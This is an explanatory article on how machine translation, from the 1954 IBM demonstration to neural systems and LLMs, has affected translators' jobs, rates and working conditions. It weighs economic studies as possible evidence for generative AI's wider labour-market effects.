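# Machine translation's effect on translators, and what it predicts about generative AI and jobs

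## Translators, interpreters and machine translation up to 2010

Machine translation (MT) is software that turns text or speech in one language into another. Researchers first demonstrated it in public in 1954, it became free to anyone with a web browser in 1997, and Google put it on phones in 2010. Translators had a machine competitor long before ChatGPT, released in November 2022, raised the same prospect for copywriters and programmers. Economists and journalists now look to translators' jobs, pay and workload for hints of what generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) will do to other occupations. For example, Carl Benedikt Frey, a professor of AI and work at Oxford, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes have linked heavier use of Google Translate in parts of the United States to slower growth in translators' jobs.

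### The occupation and its market

Translators work on written text, and interpreters work with speech or sign language. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Interpreters and Translators*, describes these as different skills but counts them as one occupation, with about 73,900 jobs in 2025. Interpreters in courtrooms, hospitals and conference halls work either while the speaker is talking or in the pauses, whereas translators usually receive a file and return the translation by a deadline. Text MT competes with translators first, so a joint count can mislead. The Bureau expects demand for American Sign Language interpreters to grow with the use of video relay calls, and that growth can hide a fall in paid translation.

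Most buyers of translation are organisations, such as manufacturers that need manuals, game studios that need dialogue and menus, hospitals that need consent forms, and publishers that need novels. Some large buyers keep translators on staff, including the European Union, the United Nations, the BBC and eBay (Cragie, Higgins and Gambarotta, *Working translator*). Many others use an agency, known in the trade as a language service provider. The agency finds a translator for each language and subject, manages the checking, and charges the client more than it pays the translator. Joss Moorkens (2020), in *Translation in the neoliberal era*, describes agencies that rely on freelancers to keep up with demand and base their prices on not having to pay for sick leave, pensions or desks.

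Estimates of the share of translators who freelance vary widely. In *The Status of the Translation Profession in the European Union*, Pym, Grin and colleagues (2012) estimated that about 74% of translators in Europe were freelance and about 60% worked part-time. Most of the surveys they drew on put the freelance share between 50% and 89%. In the official American count, only 28% are self-employed, probably partly because it includes interpreters employed by schools and hospitals.

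ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by a committee that advised the US government on MT, already listed the reasons for freelancing. No staff translator can be an expert in every field, and work arrives unevenly, so an employee sometimes has too much to do and sometimes too little. A buyer who hires by the job gets a specialist each time and "never pays for time not spent in translating". The freelancer gains control over hours and, in the rarer languages, perhaps a higher income. Many large companies switched to freelancers in the 1990s. Even the European Commission's translation directorate, which has a large permanent staff, increased the share of work it outsourced from 16.4% in 1997 to 26.3% in 2008.

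Two other things weaken translators' bargaining position. Few countries restrict the title, so almost anyone can set up as a translator. Buyers can also seldom judge the translation, because they don't know the language. Pym and colleagues compare their position to that of someone buying a used car.

Freelancers mostly charge by the word. Slator, in *How Much Does Translation Cost*, reports that 91% of the agencies in its 2024 survey used per-word rates, and that in another survey 77% of linguists were paid per word of the source text and 13% per word of the translation. Under such a rate, a translator who gets faster earns more per hour, but only until the buyer learns of it and asks for a lower rate. This happened with translation memories, which software firms began to sell in the early 1990s, before MT was good enough to matter. A translation memory is a database of a translator's past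 sentences that brings up an old translation when a similar sentence recurs. Early users gained, but Moorkens recounts that large clients then began to demand discounts for every sentence that partly matched an old one. Translators who had bought the tools for a competitive edge ended up with lower rates and clients who expected more output.

### From the IBM demonstration to the Google Translate app

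On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer translating Russian sentences into English. It used six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings, according to John Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. The rules set word order and chose between meanings. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can belong to the word for coal or the word for angle. The program chose between them using a code attached to the ending that followed, and the ending *-a* led it to "angle". The team had built the system around some 60 sentences, most of them on organic chemistry. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, nonetheless forecast that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in five years, perhaps three.

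Twelve years later, ALPAC found no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. In a test with Russian physics papers, people who read raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read a human translation. A US Air Force service in which staff corrected machine output cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33. The committee also found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the government employment office in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. The committee wondered why agencies would pay for "the mechanization of a small and already economically depressed industry".

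Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, although a few projects continued and Georgetown's had already lost its funding in 1963. He thinks the committee was right about the quality of the output, but faults it for considering only what US officials and scientists wanted to read in Russian, when trade was already creating other translation needs.

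Those other needs became clear once MT went online. *Online and Free! Ten Years of Online Machine Translation* (Gaspari and Hutchins, 2007) describes a service that the American network CompuServe sold to subscribers in the mid-1990s. Customers could have the raw output or pay ten times as much per word for a person to correct it. They chose the raw version in 85% of requests, but the corrected jobs tended to be longer and made up about 40% of the words. On 9 December 1997 the search engine AltaVista and the MT company Systran opened Babel Fish, which was free to everyone. More than half the texts people typed into it were under five words long.

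Professional translators made very little use of online MT. In a survey of 390 British freelancers that Gaspari and Hutchins cite, 3% used it in their jobs, while 78% used online dictionaries and glossaries.

Google began offering translation in 2001 with a commercial system it had not built. Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), by the engineer Franz Och, describes how the company then developed its own. An early version took 40 hours and 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences. A year later, the system needed less than a second per sentence, and Google launched the first languages in early 2006. The Android phone app followed in January 2010, according to Google (2011).

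By 2012 the website had more than 200 million users a month, and Och estimated that the system translated roughly as much in a day as all the world's professional translators did in a year. If so, professionals were already producing less than 0.3% of translated words. The estimate is the company's own, published without the calculations behind it. Even if it is only roughly right, it shows that a machine can produce most translated text while the occupation survives, because people mostly use the machine for text they would never have paid anyone to translate.

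### How the systems work

The 1954 program and its commercial successors depended on linguists who wrote out vocabularies and grammars by hand. Statistical machine translation, which Google used from 2006 until 2016, didn't require this work. As Och (2006) explains in *Statistical machine translation live*, engineers gave the computer billions of words, both ordinary text in the target language and documents paired with their human translations. The program uses the pairs to estimate how often a phrase in one language corresponds to a phrase in the other, and the ordinary text to estimate which words tend to follow which. To translate a new sentence, it splits the sentence into phrases, looks up candidate translations for each, and picks the combination that scores best on both counts. It works poorly when distant parts of a sentence depend on each other, and Och advised users not to try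 it on poetry.

Neural machine translation uses a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. The network turns the words of the source sentence into lists of numbers and combines them, so that each word's representation reflects the words around it. It then writes the translation piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the whole source sentence and what it has already written. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the output comes close to human translations of the same sentences. The resulting translations are much more fluent than those from systems that translate phrase by phrase. The first papers on this approach appeared around 2014, and it was the state of the art by 2016, when Google adopted it.

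A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text, and can then do many tasks, including translation. It does not need many translated documents for each pair of languages. Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2024) explain in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* that some text in each language, plus whatever translations the training data happens to include, is typically enough for reasonable quality. LLMs are closely related to neural MT. ChatGPT uses the transformer, a network design that Google first applied to translation in 2017.

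All these data-driven systems learned from translators' work. Clients commonly keep the translation memories that freelancers fill, and use them to train MT systems without paying the translators again.

### Post-editing and the demand for translators' labour

Post-editing is paid work in which a translator corrects a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. ALPAC tested it in the 1960s and found that it took as long as ordinary translation, "yet people said they were willing to do it for less per word!" Of the 22 translators in the trial, eight found it harder than translating, eight found it easier and six noticed no difference. Modern systems produce far better drafts, but the trial shows that pay per word can fall even when the machine saves no time.

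Economists distinguish two effects of a tool like machine translation. The displacement effect is the work lost when a machine does tasks that people were paid to do. The productivity effect is the work or earnings gained when a machine makes workers faster or cheaper and demand for their output grows. Which effect is stronger depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how much the quantity bought responds to a change in price.

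Suppose a tool doubles the number of words a translator finishes in an hour, and the price per word halves. If the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is constant, the quantity clients buy is proportional to price^(−*e*), so halving the price multiplies that quantity by 2^*e*. Each word now takes half the time, so the labour needed is 2^*e* / 2 times the old amount. With *e* = 1, clients buy twice as many words and labour is unchanged. With *e* = 0.5, they buy about 41% more words and labour falls to about 71% of the old amount.

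If, in addition, 30% of the text needs no human work, the remaining labour is 0.7 times the earlier figure. Moorkens and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that the level of automation should suit a text's value, risk and shelf-life. By that rule, the 30% might include online reviews, which can be published without human editing, but not a hospital's instructions to patients.

| Elasticity *e* | Labour after the tool | Labour if 30% of text needs no human |
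|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 49% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 141% | 99% |

In the last column, employment holds steady only if *e* is about 1.51, which means demand has to be quite sensitive to price.

The price need not fall in proportion to the hours per word, either. In Understanding AI's 2023 article *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, the industry analyst Arle Lommel estimates that post-edited translation costs clients about 60% of the ordinary price. If output per hour has doubled and *e* = 1, clients buy 67% more words and the hours worked fall to 83% of their previous level, while the agency or the translator keeps the rest of the saving. In ALPAC's case, where post-editing saves no time, the same price cut would raise the hours worked by 67% and cut revenue per hour by 40%. Evidence on translators therefore has to cover pay and hours as well as employment,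 because a count of jobs alone would show a boom in this case.

### What a leading indicator must satisfy

A leading indicator moves earlier than another measure and in a predictable relation to it. Translators can be one for other occupations only if they encountered capable machines first. Judging by dates alone, they did, but only with dedicated machine translation (MT) systems. LLMs reached translators and everyone else at the same time, so ChatGPT's effects on translators give no advance notice of its effects on other occupations.

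The same mechanism must also be at work in the later cases. For translators, the mechanism is a machine draft, a person who corrects it, a lower price per unit, and buyers who either order more or decide that the draft is good enough. An occupation could use the same technology and still have the opposite outcome if demand for its product is more elastic or if employers pay for something besides the text. Salaried staff, who are not paid by the word, might be affected later or differently.

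The hardest condition to meet is a roughly stable lag between translators' experience and that of other occupations. Translators' head start, measured to the release of ChatGPT, is 25 years from Babel Fish, 16 from Google's statistical system, nearly 13 from the phone app and about six from neural MT. A forecaster who picks the starting point afterwards can make almost any lag fit. Showing that the lag is stable would require several occupations to have followed translators at similar intervals.

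## Google Translate and jobs in the 2010s: the Frey and Llanos-Paredes study

After the Google Translate app reached phones in 2010, people in some parts of the United States adopted it more than people in others. Llanos-Paredes and Frey used those differences to estimate how MT affected translators. They compared changes in translators' employment and wages across 695 local labour markets (areas within which most people both live and work), as well as employers' demand for foreign languages in any kind of job. Where adoption was higher, they found lower translator employment and lower demand for all five languages they examined (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German). They presented the results to a wider readership in *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), a column published that March on the economics site VoxEU.

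### How the comparison works

The study measures use of Google Translate by how often people in an area search for it on Google. Google reports these searches as an index relative to all searches in the area. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the research, lists the other data as the American Community Survey (the Census Bureau's yearly household survey), job postings and wage records.

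In its simplest form, a regression of this kind is:

Δ*J*ᵣ = α + β·Δ*G*ᵣ + γ·*X*ᵣ + εᵣ

Here *r* is a local labour market, Δ*J*ᵣ is the percentage growth in its translator jobs, and Δ*G*ᵣ is the increase in its use of Google Translate. *X*ᵣ stands for other features of the area that might matter, such as population growth, and εᵣ is whatever remains unexplained. The constant α captures everything that affected all areas alike. The coefficient of interest, β, is the difference in job growth associated with one extra point of use. A negative β means that translator jobs grew more slowly where use rose more.

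In a made-up example, Google Translate use rises by 10 points in Area A and translator jobs grow by 30%. In Area B, use rises by 20 points and jobs grow by 23%. Use rises by 10 points more in Area B and job growth is 7 percentage points lower, so β is −0.7. This comparison is a version of difference-in-differences, which normally compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Here every area is affected, but to different degrees.

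A negative β doesn't prove that Google Translate held back translator employment. The causation could run the other way, with a shortage of translators in a town pushing its residents towards the app. Immigration could bias the result in the opposite direction. New arrivals both search for Google Translate and need interpreters in clinics and courts, so searches and demand for interpreters would rise together and hide some of the software's negative effect on jobs.

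### The instrumental variable and the placebo tests

An instrumental variable is a factor that shifts use of a technology but affects the outcome only through that use. Suppose Google improved its Portuguese translation before its Vietnamese, for reasons unconnected with American translators. Areas that already had many Portuguese speakers would then adopt the app faster. If use rose by 10 points more in those areas and translator jobs grew by seven points less, dividing −7 by 10 would again give β = −0.7. This estimate would rest only on differences in use caused by Google's engineering schedule, so a local shortage of translators could not have produced it.

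The method's weak point is its assumption that the instrument affects jobs only through Google Translate. If Portuguese-speaking communities were also growing more slowly than Vietnamese-speaking ones, they would need fewer new interpreters whatever Google did, and an effect of migration would be wrongly attributed to the software. Statistics alone cannot rule this out, so the case for an instrument always depends partly on an argument about how the world works.

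Placebo tests repeat the regression on an outcome that the technology should not have affected. A researcher might check whether use of Google Translate after 2010 correlates with the growth of translator jobs before 2010, or with the growth of an occupation unrelated to languages. If it does, the areas differed in some other way. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) ran such a check in their study of industrial robots, which also compares local labour markets, and found that the areas most exposed to robots after 1990 had not followed a different trend before then.

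Llanos-Paredes and Frey report that an instrumental variable estimate and "a host of placebo regressions" support the negative relationship. These tests address the objection that people used Google Translate most in places where translators were already doing badly, and they make the direction of the effect considerably more credible than a correlation alone would.

### Translators' jobs and pay

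The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Second-hand accounts give a figure of about 0.7 but differ on its units. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) links a "slight uptick" in Google Translate use to a 0.71% drop in translator job growth, while the Coconote notes link each 1% increase in use to a drop of 0.7 percentage points. If jobs would otherwise have grown by 30%, the first version would reduce growth to 29.8% and the second to 29.3%. The percentage-point version is the more natural reading of a regression on growth rates, but it also depends on what counts as a 1% increase in a search index.

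The VoxEU summary refers to "a decline in translator employment" in areas with higher adoption, meaning a decline relative to other areas. Frey writes of jobs that failed to emerge, and the national figures fit that description. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of American interpreters and translators rose steeply until around 2010, when growth slowed almost to a stop. A national slowdown could have many causes, including the weak economy after the 2008 financial crisis. The regional comparison is useful because a national recession affects areas with heavy and light use of Google Translate roughly equally.

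The evidence on pay is thinner. Llanos-Paredes and Frey set out to study both wages and employment, but their abstract reports a negative effect only on employment. Mindplex says wages dipped after Google Translate's "2007 debut" and later recovered as translators moved to complex work that the software could not do. That dip would have begun about three years before the phone app, which the study relies on for its timing, and would have overlapped with the recession. The Financial Times finds that translators' pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked at about the same time as the slowdown in jobs, then started to fall. Both accounts could be right, since a wage can recover in dollars while falling behind other wages. Average pay can also rise because the worst-paid translators have left.

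Frey adds that the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, and treats this as an expansion that coincided with anxiety among translators. Revenue rose by about 10% while consumer prices rose by about 18%, so it shrank in real terms. Clients may still have bought many more words at lower prices, because revenue totals don't separate volume from price. But the totals give little sign of a boom in spending that would have offset the time saved per word.

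### Where the 28,000 missing jobs come from

Frey puts the national effect at approximately 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than might have been expected without widespread adoption. His essay gives the total without the working. An estimate of this kind normally comes from applying β to every area and adding up the results:

jobs not created = sum over all areas of (|β| / 100) × Δ*G*ᵣ × (translator jobs in *r* at the start)

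In the invented example, Area A loses 7 jobs (0.7% × 10 × 100) and Area B loses 14. Together they have 21 fewer jobs than if nobody had used Google Translate and both areas had grown by 37%.

A shortfall of 28,000 jobs over 13 years is a little over 2,100 a year, which is small for the American economy but large for this occupation. Slator reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 78,300 jobs in 2023, 32% of them held by self-employed people. Adding the missing jobs would give about 106,300, or 36% more. The shortfall is also more than half the number of employees in the occupation, about 53,000.

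These ratios are rough, partly because the Bureau counts jobs and gets most of its figures from employers, while the census survey asks households and classifies people by their main job. A teacher who also interprets part-time on a court's payroll is counted as an interpreter in the employers' figures but as a teacher in the census survey. The study used the census survey, so dividing its 28,000 by a Bureau total mixes two definitions of the occupation.

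The total also covers several technologies, from Google's statistical system to ChatGPT in roughly the last year of the period. A single β averages their effects, even though the software of 2010 could replace much less paid work than the software of 2023.

### From local differences to a national total

Estimating the national job loss from differences between areas requires assuming that MT had no additional effect that was the same in every area, and the regression cannot test this. In the example with two invented areas, suppose cheap translation also led companies everywhere to do more business abroad, which created 10 extra translator jobs in each area. The observed totals of 130 and 123 already include those jobs, and β is still −0.7 because both areas gained equally. But without MT each area would have had 127 translators, not 137, so the true national loss is one job, while the calculation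 above still gives 21. If MT had instead destroyed 10 additional jobs in each area, the true loss would be 41.

Like Llanos-Paredes and Frey, Huang (2025) finds weaker employment in US areas that adopted more AI, but she warns in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that such estimates "only identify relative effects". She estimates the national effect with a model of many regions that trade with one another. In the model, when one more firm in every thousand adopts AI, the share of the population in work changes by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much money AI saves. The same local evidence is therefore compatible with a national loss or gain in employment.

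Her study concerns AI in general, and results for the whole economy may not apply to a single occupation. If MT makes American firms more productive, most of the new jobs will go to people who are not translators, so a large hidden gain for translators is less likely. The 28,000 figure is best read as an estimate of the loss assuming MT had no effect common to all areas. The real loss could be well above or below it.

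### Searches, agencies and work that crosses borders

Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation software company Bureau Works, argues that the public's searches are weak evidence about the market for professional translation. Gomes reports in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?* Fairman's point that ordinary people use Google Translate to read a web page, while large companies buy translation through procurement teams and long-term contracts. Fairman has an interest in the answer because his company sells tools for managing machine and human translation, but he also knows how the buyers behave.

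This is a serious problem for the measure, because search data don't include agencies that connect their software directly to an MT system or people who open the app on a phone without searching for it. But if searches are a noisy measure of the use that matters, the noise tends to pull β towards zero, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate. The objection would overturn the result only if searches tracked something else that harmed translators' employment, which the placebo tests are designed to detect.

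Fairman also objects that fewer advertisements need not mean less work, because agencies rely on established pools of freelancers and don't advertise each time they need a translator. This objection applies to the study's results on language skills, which are based on job advertisements. It applies much less to the results on translators' employment, which come from a census survey in which people, including the self-employed, report their occupations. The survey would still miss many people who translate on the side.

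A harder problem is that translators may work for clients in other areas. If a translator in Denver works mainly for clients in New York and they switch to MT, the translator loses work even if nobody in Denver has searched for MT. Such losses spread across the country and blur the comparison between areas, which again would usually make the estimated effect too small. Interpreters in hospitals and courts, however, mostly work where they live. Because the official count includes them, the regional result may reflect local interpreting more than document translation.

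Fairman suggests that jobs missing from the American figures may exist in Brazil, Vietnam or Japan, since agencies can now hire anywhere. If offshoring affected all American areas equally, the constant α would absorb the effect and β would not change. Offshoring would bias the result only if work moved abroad faster from the areas that used Google Translate most. Even so, a job that MT allowed an agency to move from Ohio to São Paulo is lost to American translators but not to translators as a whole, and the 28,000 figure doesn't separate such jobs from those that disappeared.

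### Language skills in other occupations

Far more people, including nurses, salespeople and call-centre staff, use a foreign language at work than translate for a living. Frey describes an analysis of millions of job advertisements, in which areas with heavy use of MT had significantly fewer advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. As with translators' jobs, this seems to be mostly slower growth rather than a fall. According to the Coconote notes, postings for Spanish, Chinese and German "grew significantly less" where MT use was high.

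The effect was milder in IT and engineering. Frey attributes this to advanced technical roles still needing people who can handle complex conversations in another language. That is plausible, but companies in those fields were also expanding their dealings with foreign suppliers and teams, which could have kept up demand for language skills even if machine translation was just as good a substitute there. The notes record the exception specifically for Chinese, in IT, science and engineering, which fits this alternative at least as well.

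Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of demand. An employer may stop listing Spanish because most local applicants already speak it.

*Breaking the Language Barriers*, a study of American stock analysts, gives more direct evidence that MT substitutes for language skills. After Google Translate added the languages of the countries where their companies did business, the analysts' forecasts for those companies became more accurate, and they asked more questions about foreign business on conference calls. Accuracy improved more for analysts with limited language skills or few resources for processing foreign information. The software thus narrowed the advantage of analysts who could read the language, which gives brokerages less reason to hire for that skill.

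The American results may not apply to countries where English is the language in demand. The OECD finds that employers in selected European countries ask for English most often in job postings, followed by French, German and Spanish. English is often the working language in European offices, and an app that translates documents does not let someone take part in a meeting.

### Stable vacancies in ten countries

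*Not lost in translation* (Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz, 2023), an OECD working paper, seems to contradict the American findings. It tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019, when neural MT replaced statistical MT. Lightcast, which supplied the data, describes little change in the number of postings over the period in *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*. The United States and Canada had the most postings, with notable growth between 2018 and 2019. Postings in the United Kingdom fell considerably between 2016 and 2017 and were stable afterwards. In *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), Lightcast economist Layla O'Kane concluded that translators "aren't being replaced by AI, they're using it to get more done".

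The vacancy counts don't support so strong a conclusion. They don't show how many vacancies there would have been without MT, which is what Llanos-Paredes and Frey try to estimate. Vacancies could have stayed flat despite a large loss to MT if demand would otherwise have grown. Fairman's point about freelancers also applies more strongly here, because the OECD's evidence on the occupation consists of job advertisements. Agencies could have cut rates or sent out less work without advertising fewer posts. The counts do make it unlikely that salaried hiring collapsed during the first three years of neural MT. That agrees with the American evidence, in which the occupation grew more slowly during the 2010s but did not shrink.

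### More trade on an online marketplace

MT might also have helped translators indirectly by increasing business between countries. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) found that an improved MT system eBay introduced in 2014 raised exports on the platform by 17.5%. Differences between kinds of sale suggested that translation worked by cutting search costs, the time and effort a buyer spends finding and understanding a product. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) notes that products that are harder to search for tended to benefit more.

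Jacques Melitz and Farid Toubal, in a VoxEU reply to predictions of a surge in world trade, give the increase as 10.9%, for American sales to Latin America. They cite the study as forthcoming in *Management Science*, so the lower figure may come from a revised version. Their main objection, which applies to either figure, is that American sellers on eBay may have taken customers from other American firms selling to Latin America, or that exports to Latin America may have replaced exports to other regions. They compare this to a new bakery near someone's home, which can win all of that person's custom without selling them more bread than they ate before. A comparison of more and less affected sellers cannot by itself establish a total, which is also the difficulty with the 28,000 jobs.

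They also doubt that translation can remove most of the language barrier. They earlier estimated that only about 30–35% of a common language's effect on trade between two countries came through sharing an official language, which they treat as the part translation can replace. The rest came through direct conversation and the affinities that go with it.

Even if the whole 17.5% was new trade, it would have directly created little work for translators. An eBay seller was unlikely to pay someone to translate the title of a second-hand camera lens into Spanish, so the extra exports took no work from professionals. They created work only where sellers grew large enough to need contracts, manuals or customer service in the buyer's language.

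## Neural translation and chatbots: translators' work, pay and numbers from 2016 to 2026

In late 2016 Google began to replace its statistical system with a neural one, switching languages at different times. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), people who compared the two systems' output side by side found roughly 60% fewer errors in the neural translations for several popular language pairs. The switch was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that affects some groups and not others. Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal used it in *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, which tracks orders for human translation on a large online freelance marketplace. They counted paid jobs instead of relying on Google searches, which may reveal little about the professional market.

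### Neural translation on a freelance platform

Yilmaz and colleagues use difference-in-differences to remove whatever affected all languages alike, such as a change in the marketplace's fees. In its simplest form, with *Y* as the number of orders, the estimate is:

δ = (ln *Y* after − ln *Y* before) for switched languages − (ln *Y* after − ln *Y* before) for other languages

Suppose monthly orders in the switched languages fall from 1,000 to 900, while orders in the others rise from 500 to 525. The others grew by 5%, so without the switch the first group should have reached 1,050. The actual 900 orders are 14% below that, and the formula gives the same result (δ = −0.154, and e^−0.154 is about 0.86).

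The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends if Google had changed nothing. This assumption would fail if Google had started with languages whose translation markets were already slowing. A staggered switch makes such a coincidence less likely, because orders would have to start falling on several dates, each time just as Google switched a new group of languages.

Orders for regular translation fell by 13–20%, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Translators' earnings also fell, but prices did not change significantly, so the loss came from fewer orders. Cutting prices would probably have helped little, because a freelancer cannot undercut a free service and the clients who stayed wanted something it did not provide.

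Neural translation had no detectable effect on transcreation, the adaptation of texts such as advertising slogans to another culture. Yilmaz and colleagues call regular translation an analytical task and transcreation an intuitive one. An earlier version of their paper, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, reports only a stronger effect on analytical texts than on texts with cultural and emotional elements.

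After ChatGPT's release, orders fell for both kinds of work, including creative translation, and by substantially more than after the neural switch. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, also found that ChatGPT displaced freelance translators. The causal evidence is somewhat weaker for ChatGPT than for neural translation, because ChatGPT became available for all major languages at once, so researchers could not compare languages that had switched with languages that had not. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about forecasts based on translators' experience. A forecaster in 2018 might have concluded that creative translators were safe because their work had survived the neural switch, yet orders for that work fell on the same marketplace after the next generation of software arrived.

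Online marketplaces cover a small part of the labour market and run on short contracts, so demand there can drop faster than elsewhere. A company can stop giving work to a freelancer immediately, but it may keep a salaried translator until they leave. The OECD's vacancy counts stayed fairly flat during the same years, which suggests that demand did drop faster on the marketplaces.

### Stronger models, faster translators

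In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) measured how LLMs affected the work of translators who used them. He recruited 300 professionals through the platforms Freelancer and Fiverr to translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 LLMs, assigned at random. Three experienced translators graded the results on a seven-point scale.

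With a model, translators' average time per text fell 31%, from 601 seconds to 414. Their average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71, but that difference could be due to chance. Merali then compared the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build them. For each tenfold increase in compute, translators took 12.3% less time, scored 0.25 points higher and earned 16.1% more per minute.

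The gains went mostly to slower translators. Merali split the participants by how long they took to translate a text unaided, and called the slower half low-skilled. A tenfold increase in compute cut the slower half's time by 21.1% and the faster half's by 4.9%. The label is debatable, since a slow translator may be careful rather than unskilled, but the result suggests that LLMs narrow the difference in speed between translators.

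The earnings figure doesn't show what would happen in the market. Merali paid a flat $10 for the whole set and a $2 bonus for each text that scored at least six, whatever model the translator had, so any time saved raised the translator's earnings per minute. Agencies can keep that saving by lowering their rates, as large clients did with translation memories.

Earlier evidence on neural systems was also less clear. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues had more than 30 professionals correct English–Czech machine translations. Better systems led to fewer changes, but not reliably to faster work. One likely reason is that translators still have to read both texts to know that a sentence needs no change. Zouhar and colleagues also tested only high-quality systems, while Merali's 13 models may have varied more in quality.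 His strongest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, so drafts in 2026 should need even fewer corrections.

### Post-editing rates and working conditions

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported on rate cuts by translation agencies. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, said that one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in that field had cut their per-word rates by about half.

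At $1.50, a subtitler has to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour. The 31% time saving in Merali's experiment means working 1.45 times as fast. At that speed, a translator on half the old rate would earn about 73% of the old hourly income, and a subtitler paid $1.50 would earn about 44%. These are rough estimates because subtitles differ from Merali's short texts, but post-editing would have to save far more time than it did in his experiment to make up for such cuts.

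Much of the money saved probably goes to clients. Suppose a client used to pay an agency 20 cents a word, of which the translator received 10. If post-edited work costs the client 60% of the old price, as Arle Lommel estimates, and the translator's rate halves, the client now pays 12 cents and the translator gets 5. The translator's share of the price falls from 50% to 42%, but the agency also earns less. It keeps 7 cents a word instead of 10, and has to pay for the software out of that.

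Translators told the Financial Times that the work itself had become worse. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, called post-editing "two or three times harder than pure translation work" because he has to examine the source and the machine's version together. Others said they had to hurry to protect their hourly income but were still responsible for every error. Čermoch said the job had lost the parts he loved.

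*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the complaint. It reports interviews with 19 translators, held in January and February 2026. Seven of them described studying a text's terms, tone and readers' expectations before starting to translate. A post-editor on a reduced rate has little time for this, and starts from a draft that has already been worded by machine. Translators who work for agencies or companies often have to use the tools they are given, while those who deal directly with clients can more easily keep to dictionaries and paper. The interviewees were mostly willing to use software as long as a trained translator stayed in charge. They came partly from the first author's network, so their answers don't show how common each view is.

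Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse post-editing, and that less experienced people take the jobs instead. Merali's results fit this account, because a tool that helps slow translators most makes it easier for an agency to do without fast ones. In Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs*, a National Public Radio story from 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu makes the general point that automation can preserve a job but devalue its core skill by enabling many more people to do the work.

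Some buyers go further and publish the machine's output uncorrected, and the Financial Times has heard of more companies doing so. Others still use human translators for their most important text. In 2024 the language-learning company Duolingo used machines to draft some of its course material for translators to check, but used only human translators for the text on its app's buttons, where a mistake would reach every user.

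The volume of work has fallen along with rates. New translation projects on major online marketplaces dropped by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index. This is a raw count with no comparison group, so part of the drop may have other causes. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, surveyed its members and other authors. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) reports that more than a third of the translators who replied had lost work to generative AI, and more than 40% said their income had fallen in value. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey.

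### Official job counts and forecasts

The official American figures look much less alarming. The counts in the table all come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, via Slator for 2016 and 2023, via O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* for 2024, and directly for 2025.

| Year | Jobs | Self-employed | Forecast made from that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | 22% | 80,300 by 2026 (+18%) |
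| 2023 | 78,300 | 32% | 80,100 by 2033 (+2%) |
| 2024 | 75,300 | not given | 76,600 by 2034 (+2%) |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 28% | 75,400 by 2035 (+2%) |

The occupation grew by about 8% between 2016 and 2025. It lost 4,400 jobs in the last two of those years, and would have to add 6,400 in one year to reach the forecast of 80,300. The three later forecasts are all for growth of about 2%, each from a lower starting number of jobs than the one before.

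Michigan Public reports that the Bureau changed how it collects and measures occupational data after 2018, so the editions are not strictly comparable and growth figures that span that date are unreliable. The missed forecast also doesn't measure the effect of machine translation, because the forecasters could have been wrong about immigration or trade. Frey's estimate of 28,000 missing jobs at least rests on a comparison between places.

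The same story reports that the Bureau's count grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, which seems to conflict with the Financial Times's finding that growth almost stopped around 2010. The Financial Times's data cover only employees, so growth among the self-employed might explain some of the difference. The story also cites Census Bureau data showing an 11% rise between 2020 and 2023, but the pandemic made 2020 a low starting point.

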